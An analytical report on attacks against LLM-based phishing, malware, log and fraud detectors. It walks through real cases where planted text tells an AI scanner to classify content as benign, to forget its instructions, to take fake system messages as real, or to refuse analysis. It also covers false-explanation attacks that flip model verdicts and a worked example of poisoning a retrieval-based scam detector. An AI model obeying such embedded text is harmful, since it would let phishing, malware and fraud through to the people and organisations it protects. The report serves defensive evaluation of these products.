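In one of Litvak's examples, "Sarah Jenkins" sends "Alex" a friendly email about renewing a vendor agreement, with a link to the revised document. Her address and the link are both on the domain flow.page. The model compares the two domains as instructed and finds a match, which it was told to treat as a sign of legitimacy. The email contains no threat, deadline or password request that might outweigh the match. Nine of the 11 models wrongly accepted the email.

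Each step of this reasoning is correct, but the instructions are wrong to treat matching domains as evidence of honesty, because the sender chooses both domains. In another case, Grok 4.1 Fast flagged the link's path as unusual but gave more weight to the matching domains.

Litvak collected 457 replies that wrongly accepted a matching-domain email, of which 281 were long enough to contain reasoning. He writes that 98% of those cited the domain match, but his table of reasons gives 65%, so the match was a common reason by either figure.

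The example also shows a limit of the test. Litvak invented the sender addresses to fit the links, and the models did not receive authentication results. The flow.page domain appears to belong to a service where many customers publish pages, so a real attacker might be unable to send email from it that passes DMARC.

Litvak tried to fix the prompt by warning the model that attackers can make the domains match and allowing it to block an email anyway if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails rose from 30.1% to 76.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.2%. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of legitimate email. The prompt also asked whether the domain was well known, which a model can't check from an email's text, and GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established".

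### A score for usefulness, and a test set that flatters it

To compare prompts that trade missed phishing against blocked mail, Litvak combined the two rates into a score named Safetility:

Safetility = recall² / (1 + (false positive rate / 0.10)⁵)

The score squares recall, which penalises missed phishing more heavily, then divides it by a denominator that rises with the false positive rate. The denominator stays close to 1 while that rate is well below 10%, reaches 2 at exactly 10%, and then grows very quickly. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.1%, with 93.7% recall and a 3.8% false positive rate. GPT-5.2, with general instructions that balanced security and productivity, had 81.5% recall but scored only 1.2% because it blocked 22.2% of legitimate emails.

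The score shows that high recall is worth little if the product blocks everything. But Litvak chose the 10% threshold, which is lenient for email. A product that blocks one in 20 legitimate messages loses only 3% of its score, yet where phishing is rare, most of the messages it blocks would be legitimate.

The test set is a bigger problem. The sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails but only 7.3% of the phishing emails, assuming the 73 phishing emails with matching domains are the only ones. One line of code that blocks every mismatch, ignoring the email's wording, would have 92.7% recall and a 1.6% false positive rate on this set. Its Safetility would be 85.9%, almost as good as GPT-4o-mini's.

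Real legitimate emails do not always link to the sender's own domain. Colleagues share documents stored on Google's servers, and calendar invitations link to Zoom. Litvak therefore wrote another 100 legitimate emails in which the sender's domain differed from the link's. When instructed to compare the domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of these emails and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

If one legitimate email in five linked to a different domain, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of those and 3.8% of the rest, its overall false positive rate would be 17.4%. Its Safetility would fall from 87.1% to about 5%, even if it caught as much phishing as before.

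## Are real attackers targeting these products?

Some attackers are targeting these products. Since early 2025, security researchers have found text aimed at AI tools in phishing emails and in malware, including a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. It is much less clear whether this text works, since none of the reports on these cases names a product that gave a wrong verdict because of it.

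Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies benefit from finding new threats and announcing that their own products caught them.

| Seen or reported | Where the text was | Intended reader | What the text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | FRUITSHELL, a remote-control script | AI tools that read code | Gives a false, harmless purpose |
| June 2025 | Skynet, a malware sample | AI malware analysers | Orders a "no malware" verdict |
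| August 2025 | Gmail-themed phishing email | AI triage tools | Asks for long, irrelevant reasoning |
| September 2025 | Fake Booking.com invoice | AI email detectors | Orders a "benign" verdict |
| December 2025 | Package of JavaScript code | AI code scanners | Claims that the code is safe |
| May 2026 | Phishing emails | AI email detectors, according to Sublime | Pads the email with innocent text |
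| June 2026 | Phishing email | AI email detectors, according to Sublime | Imitates an AI assistant's background data |
| June 2026 | Gaslight, Mac malware | AI malware analysers | Imitates system failures |
| September 2026 | Script used against a Ukrainian target | AI code scanners | Tries to provoke a refusal |
| October 2026 | Phishing email | Inbox assistants | Tries to make the email look legitimate or urgent |

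### Emails

The August 2025 email warned its recipient that a Gmail password was about to expire. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that a researcher named Anurag found prompts hidden in the email's source. They seem designed to keep an AI triage tool busy, which would make this an availability attack. The email reached an inbox, but the article links that to the sender checks. The attacker used SendGrid, a legitimate mailing service, and the email passed two of the checks DMARC relies on, although it failed DMARC itself. The article doesn't name any AI tool that examined the email, and it describes the prompts' effect only as what could happen "if successful".

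The fake Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, was more direct. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the email security company StrongestLayer found a large block of hidden text in it. Part of the block was irrelevant comments in several languages, probably meant to confuse software that detects an email's language. The rest contained instructions for an "LLM" to classify the email as benign, along with a finished assessment that described the message as a routine, low-risk billing notice. The attachment exploited Follina, a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in 2022, to download a second file. That file also contained planted text, so the attacker apparently expected an AI tool at both stages.

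In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime described two emails. One was the phishing email mentioned earlier, with the hidden newsletter. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's product caught both. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week, and added, "We did not see it work".

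Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, and say overt orders to a model make up less than 1% of what they see. But a passage from a novel gives a model no guidance about its task. It is closer to the padding that attackers use against statistical filters, and Sublime's own ASA agent described it as a way "to evade spam filters". The attackers may have been targeting LLMs, or they may have been using an old spam-filter trick that happens to reach LLMs too.

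*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a June phishing campaign that used compromised business accounts and a fake document link. Below the link and a long blank space, small grey text imitated data about the user's open browser tabs. It was written in the first person, as if by an AI assistant, and ended with a statement that the assistant ignores embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the text was meant to make a security model adopt it as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. ASA still flagged the emails, and Sublime Security considers the attack more typical of research demonstrations than of the attacks it usually sees.

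The phisher may instead have included the text by accident. The text contains no request for a verdict and breaks off mid-sentence. It reads like the background information that a browser might give its built-in assistant, so the phisher may have written the email with such an assistant and pasted in some of that information. Scholten and Filar don't discuss this possibility, though they do suggest that part of the text could be a tracking marker.

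In October 2026, Barracuda, another email security company, reported a phishing email with a different target, the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the findings. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain, appeared to go from a mailbox to itself, and carried a trusted spam score. Its attachment was password-protected, which prevents many filters from inspecting it, and the password was in the body.

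This attack tries to get the person to trust the email. It doesn't need to change a security verdict, because an inbox assistant usually reads mail that a filter has already let through. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained instructions for the summarising AI to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. In both cases, a person has to act before any harm occurs. Barracuda also warned that planted text could make an assistant leak data, but the article gives no case of an emailed instruction that did so. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

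### Malware

Skynet is the best-known sample. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many security products. Skynet contains text telling the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed those instructions.

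The program also looked unfinished. It collected private files from the computer but only printed them on the screen, and it set up resources it never used. Check Point could only speculate about the author's motives and reported no victims. The sample shows that somebody had the idea by mid-2025, but not that criminals were using it.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the technique to FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives its operator control of a computer. FRUITSHELL predates Skynet, which Check Point's *AI Evasion* had earlier called the first documented case. The script begins with a comment telling AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. This false-context attack is crude because the script contains no code for generating prime numbers.

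Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos, the research group for which Fetterman wrote the analysis, found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four separate actors. This is good evidence of repeated use, although copying a comment takes almost no effort and people may do it without knowing whether it helps. Some copies may not be part of a crime. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. However, Fetterman cites a report from Google's threat intelligence group that it was in active use.

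The JavaScript package in the table imitated a popular tool for checking code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a user uploaded it to npm, a public code library, in February 2024. By December 2025 it had 18,988 downloads and was still available. It contained a line telling the reader to forget everything it knew and claiming that the code had passed internal tests. According to Koi, the security company that analysed the package, somebody had already detected malicious code in version 1.1.6, but harmful versions continued up to 1.2.1. The package seems to have survived because nobody removed it, whether or not the line deceived a scanner.

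In several cases from 2026, attackers tried to stop the analysis altogether. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the Ukrainian case, in which the group UAC-0099 put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script's comment. A model that refuses such requests might stop before it reaches the malicious code, which installs a program that downloads more malware. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether standard malware analysis tools were running on the computer, so it seems to have treated AI scanners as one more tool to avoid.

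ESET also summarises two cases that other companies found. In the Hades campaign, attackers planted malicious Python packages containing false system instructions, forbidden topics, and at least one prompt that told the model to report the package as clean. In the other case, an npm package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window.

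SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes the most elaborate attempt, a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. SentinelLABS links it to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and memory failures. The messages use markers like those an AI analysis tool might place around its own data, so a model could mistake them for messages from the tool and stop its analysis.

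If the scanner refers files to an analyst when it reaches no verdict, these attacks take up the defender's time, but they also draw attention to files whose authors were clearly trying to hide something.

### From attempt to success

The Gaslight messages didn't stop SentinelLABS from analysing the program, and its report doesn't name any AI tool that they did stop. Yet OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the attempt as a success, stating that the malware causes such tools to misread or abort their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". Similarly, the headline of Ferreira's *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (2026) says that scanners skip the malicious code, whereas ESET describes the same technique as an attempt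 to interfere with them.

Gaslight's success in evading other defences doesn't prove that its 38 messages work either. When SentinelLABS published its report, none of VirusTotal's static engines, which examine a file without running it, detected Gaslight. The messages are unlikely to be why, because those engines mostly look for known patterns and don't act on what English text says.

To show that planted text worked, someone would have to run the product on the same item with and without the text. For a commercial product, that usually requires the vendor's cooperation or a customer's records. Outside researchers can run the test on general-purpose models, as Check Point did in part. Talos tested techniques from real malware and found that the best ones steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Some attempts can therefore work, although Skynet's didn't. But laboratory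 tests don't show what happened at a company that received the file.

The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that misses an attack raises no alarm, and vendors mostly write about attacks they noticed. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection of any kind, but a victim whose email filter was fooled might never learn that prompt injection was the cause. A mail provider could look for such cases by searching delivered mail for planted text and checking how its detector classified those messages at the time.

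### Invisible characters with another purpose

A search like that can easily mislead, as a case from Microsoft shows. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters but that most programs don't display. An attacker can use them to write a message that people can't see but an AI assistant may still read. Researchers drew a lot of attention to this trick in 2025, and Microsoft (2026) built a search to find it in customers' email.

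The first version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. With these excluded, most of the remaining hits were harmless and came from security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding examples. On 8 February 2026 the search flagged about 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million, and the daily count later peaked at 2.37 million.

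When Microsoft examined a sample of the flagged messages, it found no instructions to an AI. The senders were offering business loans, and had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the whole word wouldn't find it. About 96% of the flagged volume fitted this campaign, which the security company Fortra had documented before the senders began using tag characters. Without the sample, the numbers would have looked like the start of a huge wave of prompt injection.

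The trick is old. SANS Internet Storm Center's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* calls invisible characters in phishing emails quite common and cites a 2021 description by Microsoft. Microsoft says the choice of character and the scale of the campaign were new. The invisible characters don't seem to have helped the attackers much. Microsoft, which sells the email filter, reports that checks that didn't rely on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages.

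Microsoft looked at only a sample, so a few real instructions could have been among the millions. Still, before the campaign, most of the hits in this very large provider's mail came from harmless senders, which suggests that few attackers were then using tag characters to address AI models. The figures don't cover text hidden with tiny fonts or matching colours, as in Sublime's examples.

### How common are the attempts?

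Most available counts lack a denominator. Sublime reports a few dozen cases in a week but not the number of emails they came from. Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, but doesn't compare them with the total amount of malware it examined. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* reports hidden, legitimate-looking text in 15.3% of sampled phishing emails, but that share includes padding meant for any kind of filter.

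Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) comes closer. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on computers protected by the company's product. It concludes that most such malware is demonstration code, security tests or researchers' submissions. The 405 also include programs that merely use an AI company's name or contain AI-written code, so the figures don't show what share of prompt-injection samples reached protected computers. Still, they do show that a sample on VirusTotal wasn't necessarily used in an attack.

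Google searched a public archive of web pages for planted instructions. According to a summary on daily.dev, most were pranks, experiments or attempts to influence search results, but malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The summary doesn't give the starting number, and the pattern may be different in email.

Steve Wilson, a specialist in AI security, told ReversingLabs that attackers were experimenting and that underground sellers offered tools for this, but that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email. The cases found so far fit his account. A large mail provider could test it by publishing what share of all malicious email contains text addressed to a model, and what share of those emails its detector let through.

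## What is different about fraud and scam analysis?

Fraud analysis is the third field that Orenstein and Birman name, and the term covers at least three jobs. A product may assess suspected scam messages and phone calls, payments and accounts, or documents such as insurance claims and invoices. The amount of evidence that comes from the attacker varies greatly among these jobs.

| Job | What the attacker writes | What the institution records |
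|---|---|---|
| Scam message or call | The wording, the claimed identity, links and phone numbers, the caller's half of a conversation | Often little: perhaps earlier reports about the same number |
| Payment or account | The payment note, the merchant name, whatever an applicant types into a form | Amount, time, device, account history |
| Claim, invoice or other document | The whole uploaded file and its name | The policy or purchase order, earlier claims, past payments |

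The attacker chooses the amount of a payment but can't misreport it, so the amount belongs in the last column. If a thief moves $4,000, the transaction record shows $4,000, whatever the thief writes in the payment note.

Nearly all the published attack tests on LLMs in this field concern messages.

### Scam messages after a rewrite

In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs as scam detectors. They collected 530 scam messages and 544 legitimate ones, and had GPT-4 write 126 disguised scams. They told it to drop urgency and unusual payment demands, use a neutral professional tone, and occasionally mention a real place or institution.

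The table shows recall when the prompt included a few labelled examples. In the last two columns, those examples were themselves disguised scams.

| Model | Ordinary scams | Disguised scams | Disguised scams, with disguised examples | Precision in that last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

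Disguising the scams by rewriting them lowered each model's recall by 13 to 15 points. Better examples restored much of the lost recall for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but a third of Claude's warnings then concerned legitimate messages, as did about half of Llama's. All three models are now old. The sample is also small. If the test used all 126 disguised scams, 15 points is about 19 messages. The ordinary and disguised sets also differ in size, so the drop is not an attack success rate on matched messages.

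The examples in the prompt mattered at least as much as the disguise. Without examples, GPT-3.5 caught 90% of ordinary scams, but its precision of 0.65 means it also flagged nearly half of the legitimate messages. With examples, it flagged about 9% of the legitimate messages.

A scam can unfold over many messages, and the first one only has to get a reply. A scammer therefore has more freedom than a phisher to reword the opening message, and a detector that reads only that message may have very little to go on. For example, a fake lender's rewritten offer still asks the reader to make contact by email or WhatsApp, and the lender could ask for an advance fee much later. It is less clear whether a vague recruitment advert is still a scam after being rewritten to offer a ten-week software internship with mentoring and social events.

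### Voting among models

A year later, *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) put four conventional classifiers in front of an LLM. If all four agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained on scam messages decides. If Llama's reply contains neither "yes" nor "no", the four classifiers decide by majority vote.

The researchers tested this system on their 2024 messages. Llama had an accuracy of 0.59 with examples in its prompt and no extra training. Most of the gain came from training, which raised accuracy to 0.87. Voting raised it to 0.90, with a recall of 0.85. One of the four conventional classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, labels a message according to the most similar messages in its training data, and it reached an accuracy of 0.86 by itself.

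These scores probably overstate the system's performance. The instructions for writing the disguised training messages were almost the same as those for the test messages, so the system was trained on much the same disguise it was tested on. The training and test data also came from similar sources, and a note to "Ashley" about a meeting appears among the printed examples of both. If more messages overlap, the scores for k-nearest neighbours would be especially inflated, because it could find the test message itself in its training data.

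Voting also changes the attack surface. The full system processed 1,200 messages in 995 seconds, compared with 2,296 seconds for the trained LLM alone. If the conventional classifiers take almost no time, the LLM processed only about 520 of those messages. An attacker who gets all four classifiers to label a message "not a scam", for instance by padding it with innocent words, bypasses the LLM. Chang and colleagues tested neither this attack nor prompt injection.

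Recall also varied by scam type, from 0.98 for loan scams to 0.73 for romance scams. That fits the delayed-request problem, since a romance scammer may talk about affection for weeks before mentioning money.

Phone scams have had less attention. In *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote transcripts of scam calls by rephrasing suspicious terms and adding harmless sentences, and the rewritten transcripts fooled conventional machine-learning classifiers. The test does not show how well an LLM would detect the same calls.

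### When the scam targets the assistant

In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM that helps or represents a person would be deceived by a scam. They started from 146 real fraud cases and had DeepSeek-R1 write 2,141 opening messages, half in English and half in Chinese. It also wrote three follow-ups to each message, which add credibility, then urgency, then emotional pressure.

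The model under test either gave advice as a helpful assistant or played a person who had received the message. GPT-4o-mini judged each reply. The tested model passed if it recognised the fraud and failed if it went along with the request. If it asked for more details, it received the next follow-up. A model that was still asking after four rounds also failed.

The table shows the share of frauds that four of the 15 models resisted.

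| Model | All cases | Fake jobs, as adviser | Fake jobs, playing a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.55% | 97.67% | 73.67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.27% | 83.67% | 13.67% |
| GPT-4o | 75.29% | 76.67% | 1.33% |
| GLM-3 Turbo | 38.92% | 2.67% | 0.33% |

The last column is alarming for anyone who wants an agent to apply for jobs for them. Some of the failures may come from role-play, though. A model playing an eager jobseeker may write what that person would write, even if it would have recognised the scam when asked directly.

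These percentages can't be used as estimates of a detector's recall. Every case was a fraud, so a model that distrusted everything would have scored 100%, and a bank has no reason to tell its scam detector to play the victim. The test also measures the effect of a scammer's persistence less well than its several rounds suggest. Only a model that asked for more details saw a follow-up, and the follow-ups were written in advance, so they couldn't respond to the model's doubts. A further round also gave an undecided model another chance to notice the fraud.

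*FraudShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence on the same cases. An LLM first tags words that suggest urgency, suspicious details, requests for sensitive data or claims of authority, and the assistant then reads the tagged message. Across four models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, resistance rose by an average of 23.88% for models acting as advisers and 47.17% for models playing a person. General safety prompts did not help, and some made the models easier to deceive.

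### Payments and accounts

No published experiment seems to have attacked an LLM that judges payments, money-laundering alerts or insurance claims. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 works, 18 of them on fraud and investigation, and found no test of a complete fraud review that combined several kinds of attack under realistic conditions. One of the most detailed systems it covers uses LLM agents to investigate card fraud. Its developers evaluated the evidence found and the logic of the conclusions in 500 investigations, but did not test the system against an attacker. Banks may have run such tests privately, and Gabani points out that publishing the details could help criminals.

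There is more work on conventional models. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) attacks classifiers of card payments, and *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) alters medical claim records. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for estimating what an attacker can really do, because it separates the fields a fraudster can change from those the institution controls.

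A financial record also has to make sense. For a loan of *L* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *t* months, the monthly instalment must be

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If attack software changes the amount but not the instalment, the record becomes impossible, and a bank could reject it before running any model.

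Zeng and colleagues attacked a small neural network under increasingly realistic rules. The table shows the number of valid records whose verdict changed, averaged over three runs.

| Rule for the attack | Online card payments | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Change anything, then discard impossible records | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Keep the record valid during the attack | 93.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Keep it valid and change only what the attacker controls | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

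Protecting the institution's fields nearly eliminated the attack for card payments but not for loans, where the model relied on things borrowers state about themselves, which can include their income and the purpose of the loan. The count for loans even rose, because every altered record was now valid. The careless test in the first row would have wrongly made the loan model look almost invulnerable.

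The loan data cover defaults, which need not involve fraud, and the attacker had full access to the model. The counts include any change of verdict, so they may include legitimate records that the attack caused the model to label suspicious. But the contrast supports the earlier point from website detection that independent evidence protects a product only if the verdict depends on it.

An LLM could weaken that protection. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) argues that LLMs could use the information in text, which conventional fraud models miss. In a payment, much of that text comes from the other party. Blue41, a security company, lists payment references and merchant details among the fields that can carry an outsider's text into a bank's LLM. In its example, planted text makes the bank's customer assistant display a phishing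 message inside the bank's app. That assistant does not judge fraud, but a fraud model that reads payment references would receive the same text.

Money-laundering checks can draw on even less controlled material. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) describe an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person and calculates a risk score. They evaluate it on sanctioned people, people on watchlists, politicians and similar figures, and names from academic sources. A separate test would be needed to show whether a launderer could lower the score by publishing a few flattering articles, or whether a rival could raise it with false ones.

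### Claims, invoices and other documents

In an insurance claim, the claimant writes the account of the accident and supplies the photographs and receipts. If the claim is fraudulent, that account is a false explanation, so a false-context attack on the model may look like the fraud the model is supposed to detect. The insurer has to check the account against something the claimant didn't write, such as a police report or the policy's start date.

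*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that extracts information from claims files, mainly medical records, and leaves adversarial scenarios to future research. The closest tests use related kinds of paperwork. Taktile (2026), which sells decision software to financial firms, had its underwriting and security experts write 53 prompt injections. Models resisted 93.2% of them on average, and 97.7% once the software labelled untrusted content. The remaining failures were mostly injections inside uploaded documents, where a dishonest claimant or supplier would put them.

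*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests whether models can spot instructions planted in legal contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 always gave tampered contracts a higher suspicion score than their clean originals, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always did. These results are encouraging for a company worried about instruction overrides, but they are little evidence that a model would catch an invoice for work nobody did. Such an invoice needs only a plausible description and a bank account number, with no instruction to the model. The tests also don't measure how often a model approves a fraudulent claim.

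### Changing what the product learns

A patient attacker can also exploit a fraud system's dependence on its own past verdicts. A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later, and some victims never do. Until then, the payment looks ordinary in the bank's records. If the bank uses those records to train a model or as examples for an LLM, the system learns from undiscovered fraud that similar payments are safe.

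Spam filters had this problem long before LLMs. Many learn from users who click "spam" or "not spam", so a spammer with enough mailboxes can mark their own mail "not spam" and train the filter to let it through. Spammers can also fill obvious spam with everyday words. As users report it, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

LLM products often take in new information without any model training. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) describes a scam detector that does this through retrieval. The LLM first identifies a message's tone, requests and other features. The system uses these to search a collection of confirmed scams and company policies and adds the results to the prompt, and the LLM then judges the message. In a preliminary test with ChatGPT-4 and synthetic scams, this method reduced the false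 positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5% and the share of missed scams from 7.3% to 5.8%.

New examples take effect as soon as somebody adds them, which helps the defender keep up with new scams. Any false examples an attacker managed to add would take effect just as quickly. Chan and Chan did not test this attack, and their collection contains only confirmed scam messages. A product that also stores messages its users have marked as legitimate would be more exposed.

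Stored case files are another attack surface because, as Gabani notes, they can contain text the attacker wrote, such as a message to customer support. If an LLM accepts a false explanation when summarising the first investigation of an account, that explanation may look like a fact the bank established in a later investigation, because it appears in the bank's own notes.

Gabani also covers published attacks on retrieval outside fraud. One, PoisonedRAG, plants false texts in the collection that an LLM consults. Another, from the study Semantic Chameleon, used a collection of security questions and answers. It succeeded 38% of the time when the system searched by meaning alone, and never when the system also matched exact words, so how easily an attacker can plant an example depends partly on the search software. But that attack used text optimised to exploit one search method, whereas a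 false report that closely copies a planned scam would match it in both wording and meaning.

### A small example

Suppose a detector compares each new message with the five most similar past cases. It combines the LLM's estimate from the text alone, *m*, with the share of those five cases that carry the label "scam", *r*:

score = (*m* + *r*) / 2

The detector flags a message that scores 0.6 or more. A fraudster plans to pose as a landlord and ask for a deposit before the viewing. The LLM's estimate for this message is 0.55. Of the five most similar past cases, the four closest are scams and the fifth is legitimate.

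Before starting the scam, the fraudster sends near-copies of the message between accounts they control and reports each one as legitimate. These reports match the planned scam more closely than any older case does, so they rank above the older cases.

| False reports | Five closest cases | *r* | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 scam, 1 legitimate | 0.8 | 0.675 | Flagged |
| 1 | 4 scam, 1 legitimate | 0.8 | 0.675 | Flagged |
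| 2 | 3 scam, 2 legitimate | 0.6 | 0.575 | Passed |
| 3 | 2 scam, 3 legitimate | 0.4 | 0.475 | Passed |

The first false report has no effect, because it only replaces the genuine legitimate case. The second is enough, whether the collection holds a thousand cases or ten million, because only the five nearest count. By contrast, a spammer trying to change a filter's learned weights has to compete with reports from all the filter's other users.

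A real LLM doesn't average two numbers, and it might detect that three near-identical messages had suspiciously helpful reports. It might also give the examples more weight than this formula does, because the prompt presents them as settled cases.

Genuine reports correct the error slowly. If the fraudster made three false reports and now sends every victim the same text, each confirmed complaint matches the next copy exactly and ranks above the false reports. After three complaints, the five closest cases are three scams and two false reports, and the score is still 0.575. The detector starts flagging the message again after the fourth complaint, and by then the fraudster may have been collecting deposits for weeks.

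## Can malware files and log entries mislead the model that triages them?

Triage is the sorting of files and alerts by urgency before a person looks at them. Security teams need it because they receive far more than their analysts can examine. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible decisions about an unknown program: clear it as benign, flag it as malicious, or escalate it for deeper analysis. The paper tested eight LLMs on Windows files. Some escalated only a few files, most of them malware, while others escalated or flagged far more.

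### How the attacker's text reaches the model

A program file is mostly machine code and is usually too large to give to an LLM whole. Analysis software therefore extracts a shorter description that lists the file's size and date, the system functions it uses, and its strings (runs of readable characters). A decompiler may add an approximate reconstruction of the source code.

Strings can contain real clues, such as the address of a criminal's server. But the software also copies any sentence the malware's author put in the file. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites experiments in which text added to a program's source code survived compilation and decompilation and misled an analysis agent.

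Log entries need less processing because the server copies the fields listed earlier, such as the requested web address and the attempted username, straight into the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of files in cloud storage to those fields. It also warns that decoys, which defenders set up to attract intruders, can increase the risk. If a decoy lets intruders save files, they can put any text in the file names and expect a defender to read it.

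A log system may shorten or drop some attacker-written fields before the model sees them. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, therefore tests which of these fields survive in a company's log system and reach the AI agents that use it.

Malware, like log entries, can carry an attacker's text to the model that triages it, because the more suspicious a file looks, the more likely a product is to send it for analysis.

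### A false explanation inside the file

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues reported a test on 50 malicious Windows files, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly labelled malicious. They added a false explanation to each file, presenting it as part of a legitimate security product. Gemini then labelled 30 of the 35 benign. When they planted open override commands instead, it labelled none of them benign. The override command in the Skynet sample had also failed against two OpenAI models.

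The false explanation worked because it would account for the file's suspicious behaviour if it were true. Security software also watches the keyboard, takes screenshots and inspects other programs, so a model that believes the file is a security product has reason to expect all of these. Choi and colleagues compared three stories on Gemini. Calling the file an academic sample changed the verdict to benign for 14 of the 35 files, calling it an authorised security test did so for 18, and calling it a security product did so for 29. The most successful story on the phishing websites would also have explained their suspicious features if it were true.

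The story fitted Linux malware less well. A second test used 40 Linux files, many of which resembled programs that take over routers and similar devices. Such programs have little in common with security software. Gemini labelled 16 of the 40 files benign.

The other two models never labelled a Windows file benign, but they often lowered its severity rating. The table shows the verdicts on the 35 altered files. The exact split is calculated from the paper's averages.

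| Verdict after the attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 22 | 15 |
| Unknown | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Benign | 30 | 0 | 0 |

### What a lower severity is worth to an attacker

Choi and colleagues count an attack as a strict success if the verdict on a file changes from malicious to benign, and as a soft success if it changes to any lower verdict, including suspicious or unknown. The strict success rates are 86% for Gemini and zero for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude. The soft success rates are 89% for Gemini, 71% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 43% for Claude.

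The soft rate for GPT-5.5 Pro is probably too high. All three models' rates use the 35 files that Gemini had caught, regardless of how the other models classified them before the attack. The paper's analysis of confidence scores includes nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro called suspicious before and after the attack. If those nine are among the 35, the attack lowered at most 16 of its verdicts, not 25. The same correction would remove only one file from Claude's 15.

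A downgrade can still help an attacker, because analysts usually start with the most severe verdicts. Suppose 200 files arrive in a day, 30 labelled malicious and 170 suspicious, and the team has time to examine 50. They will examine all 30 malicious files. If one of those is downgraded to suspicious, the team will examine the other 29 and have time for only 21 of the 171 suspicious files, so the downgraded file has about a one in eight chance of being examined that day.

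Sava and colleagues give a model full credit for malware it either flags or escalates, so a downgrade from malicious to suspicious would not lower the model's score. That is reasonable if a team can review its whole queue, but a team that can't should also count downgrades, especially if its model escalates many harmless files.

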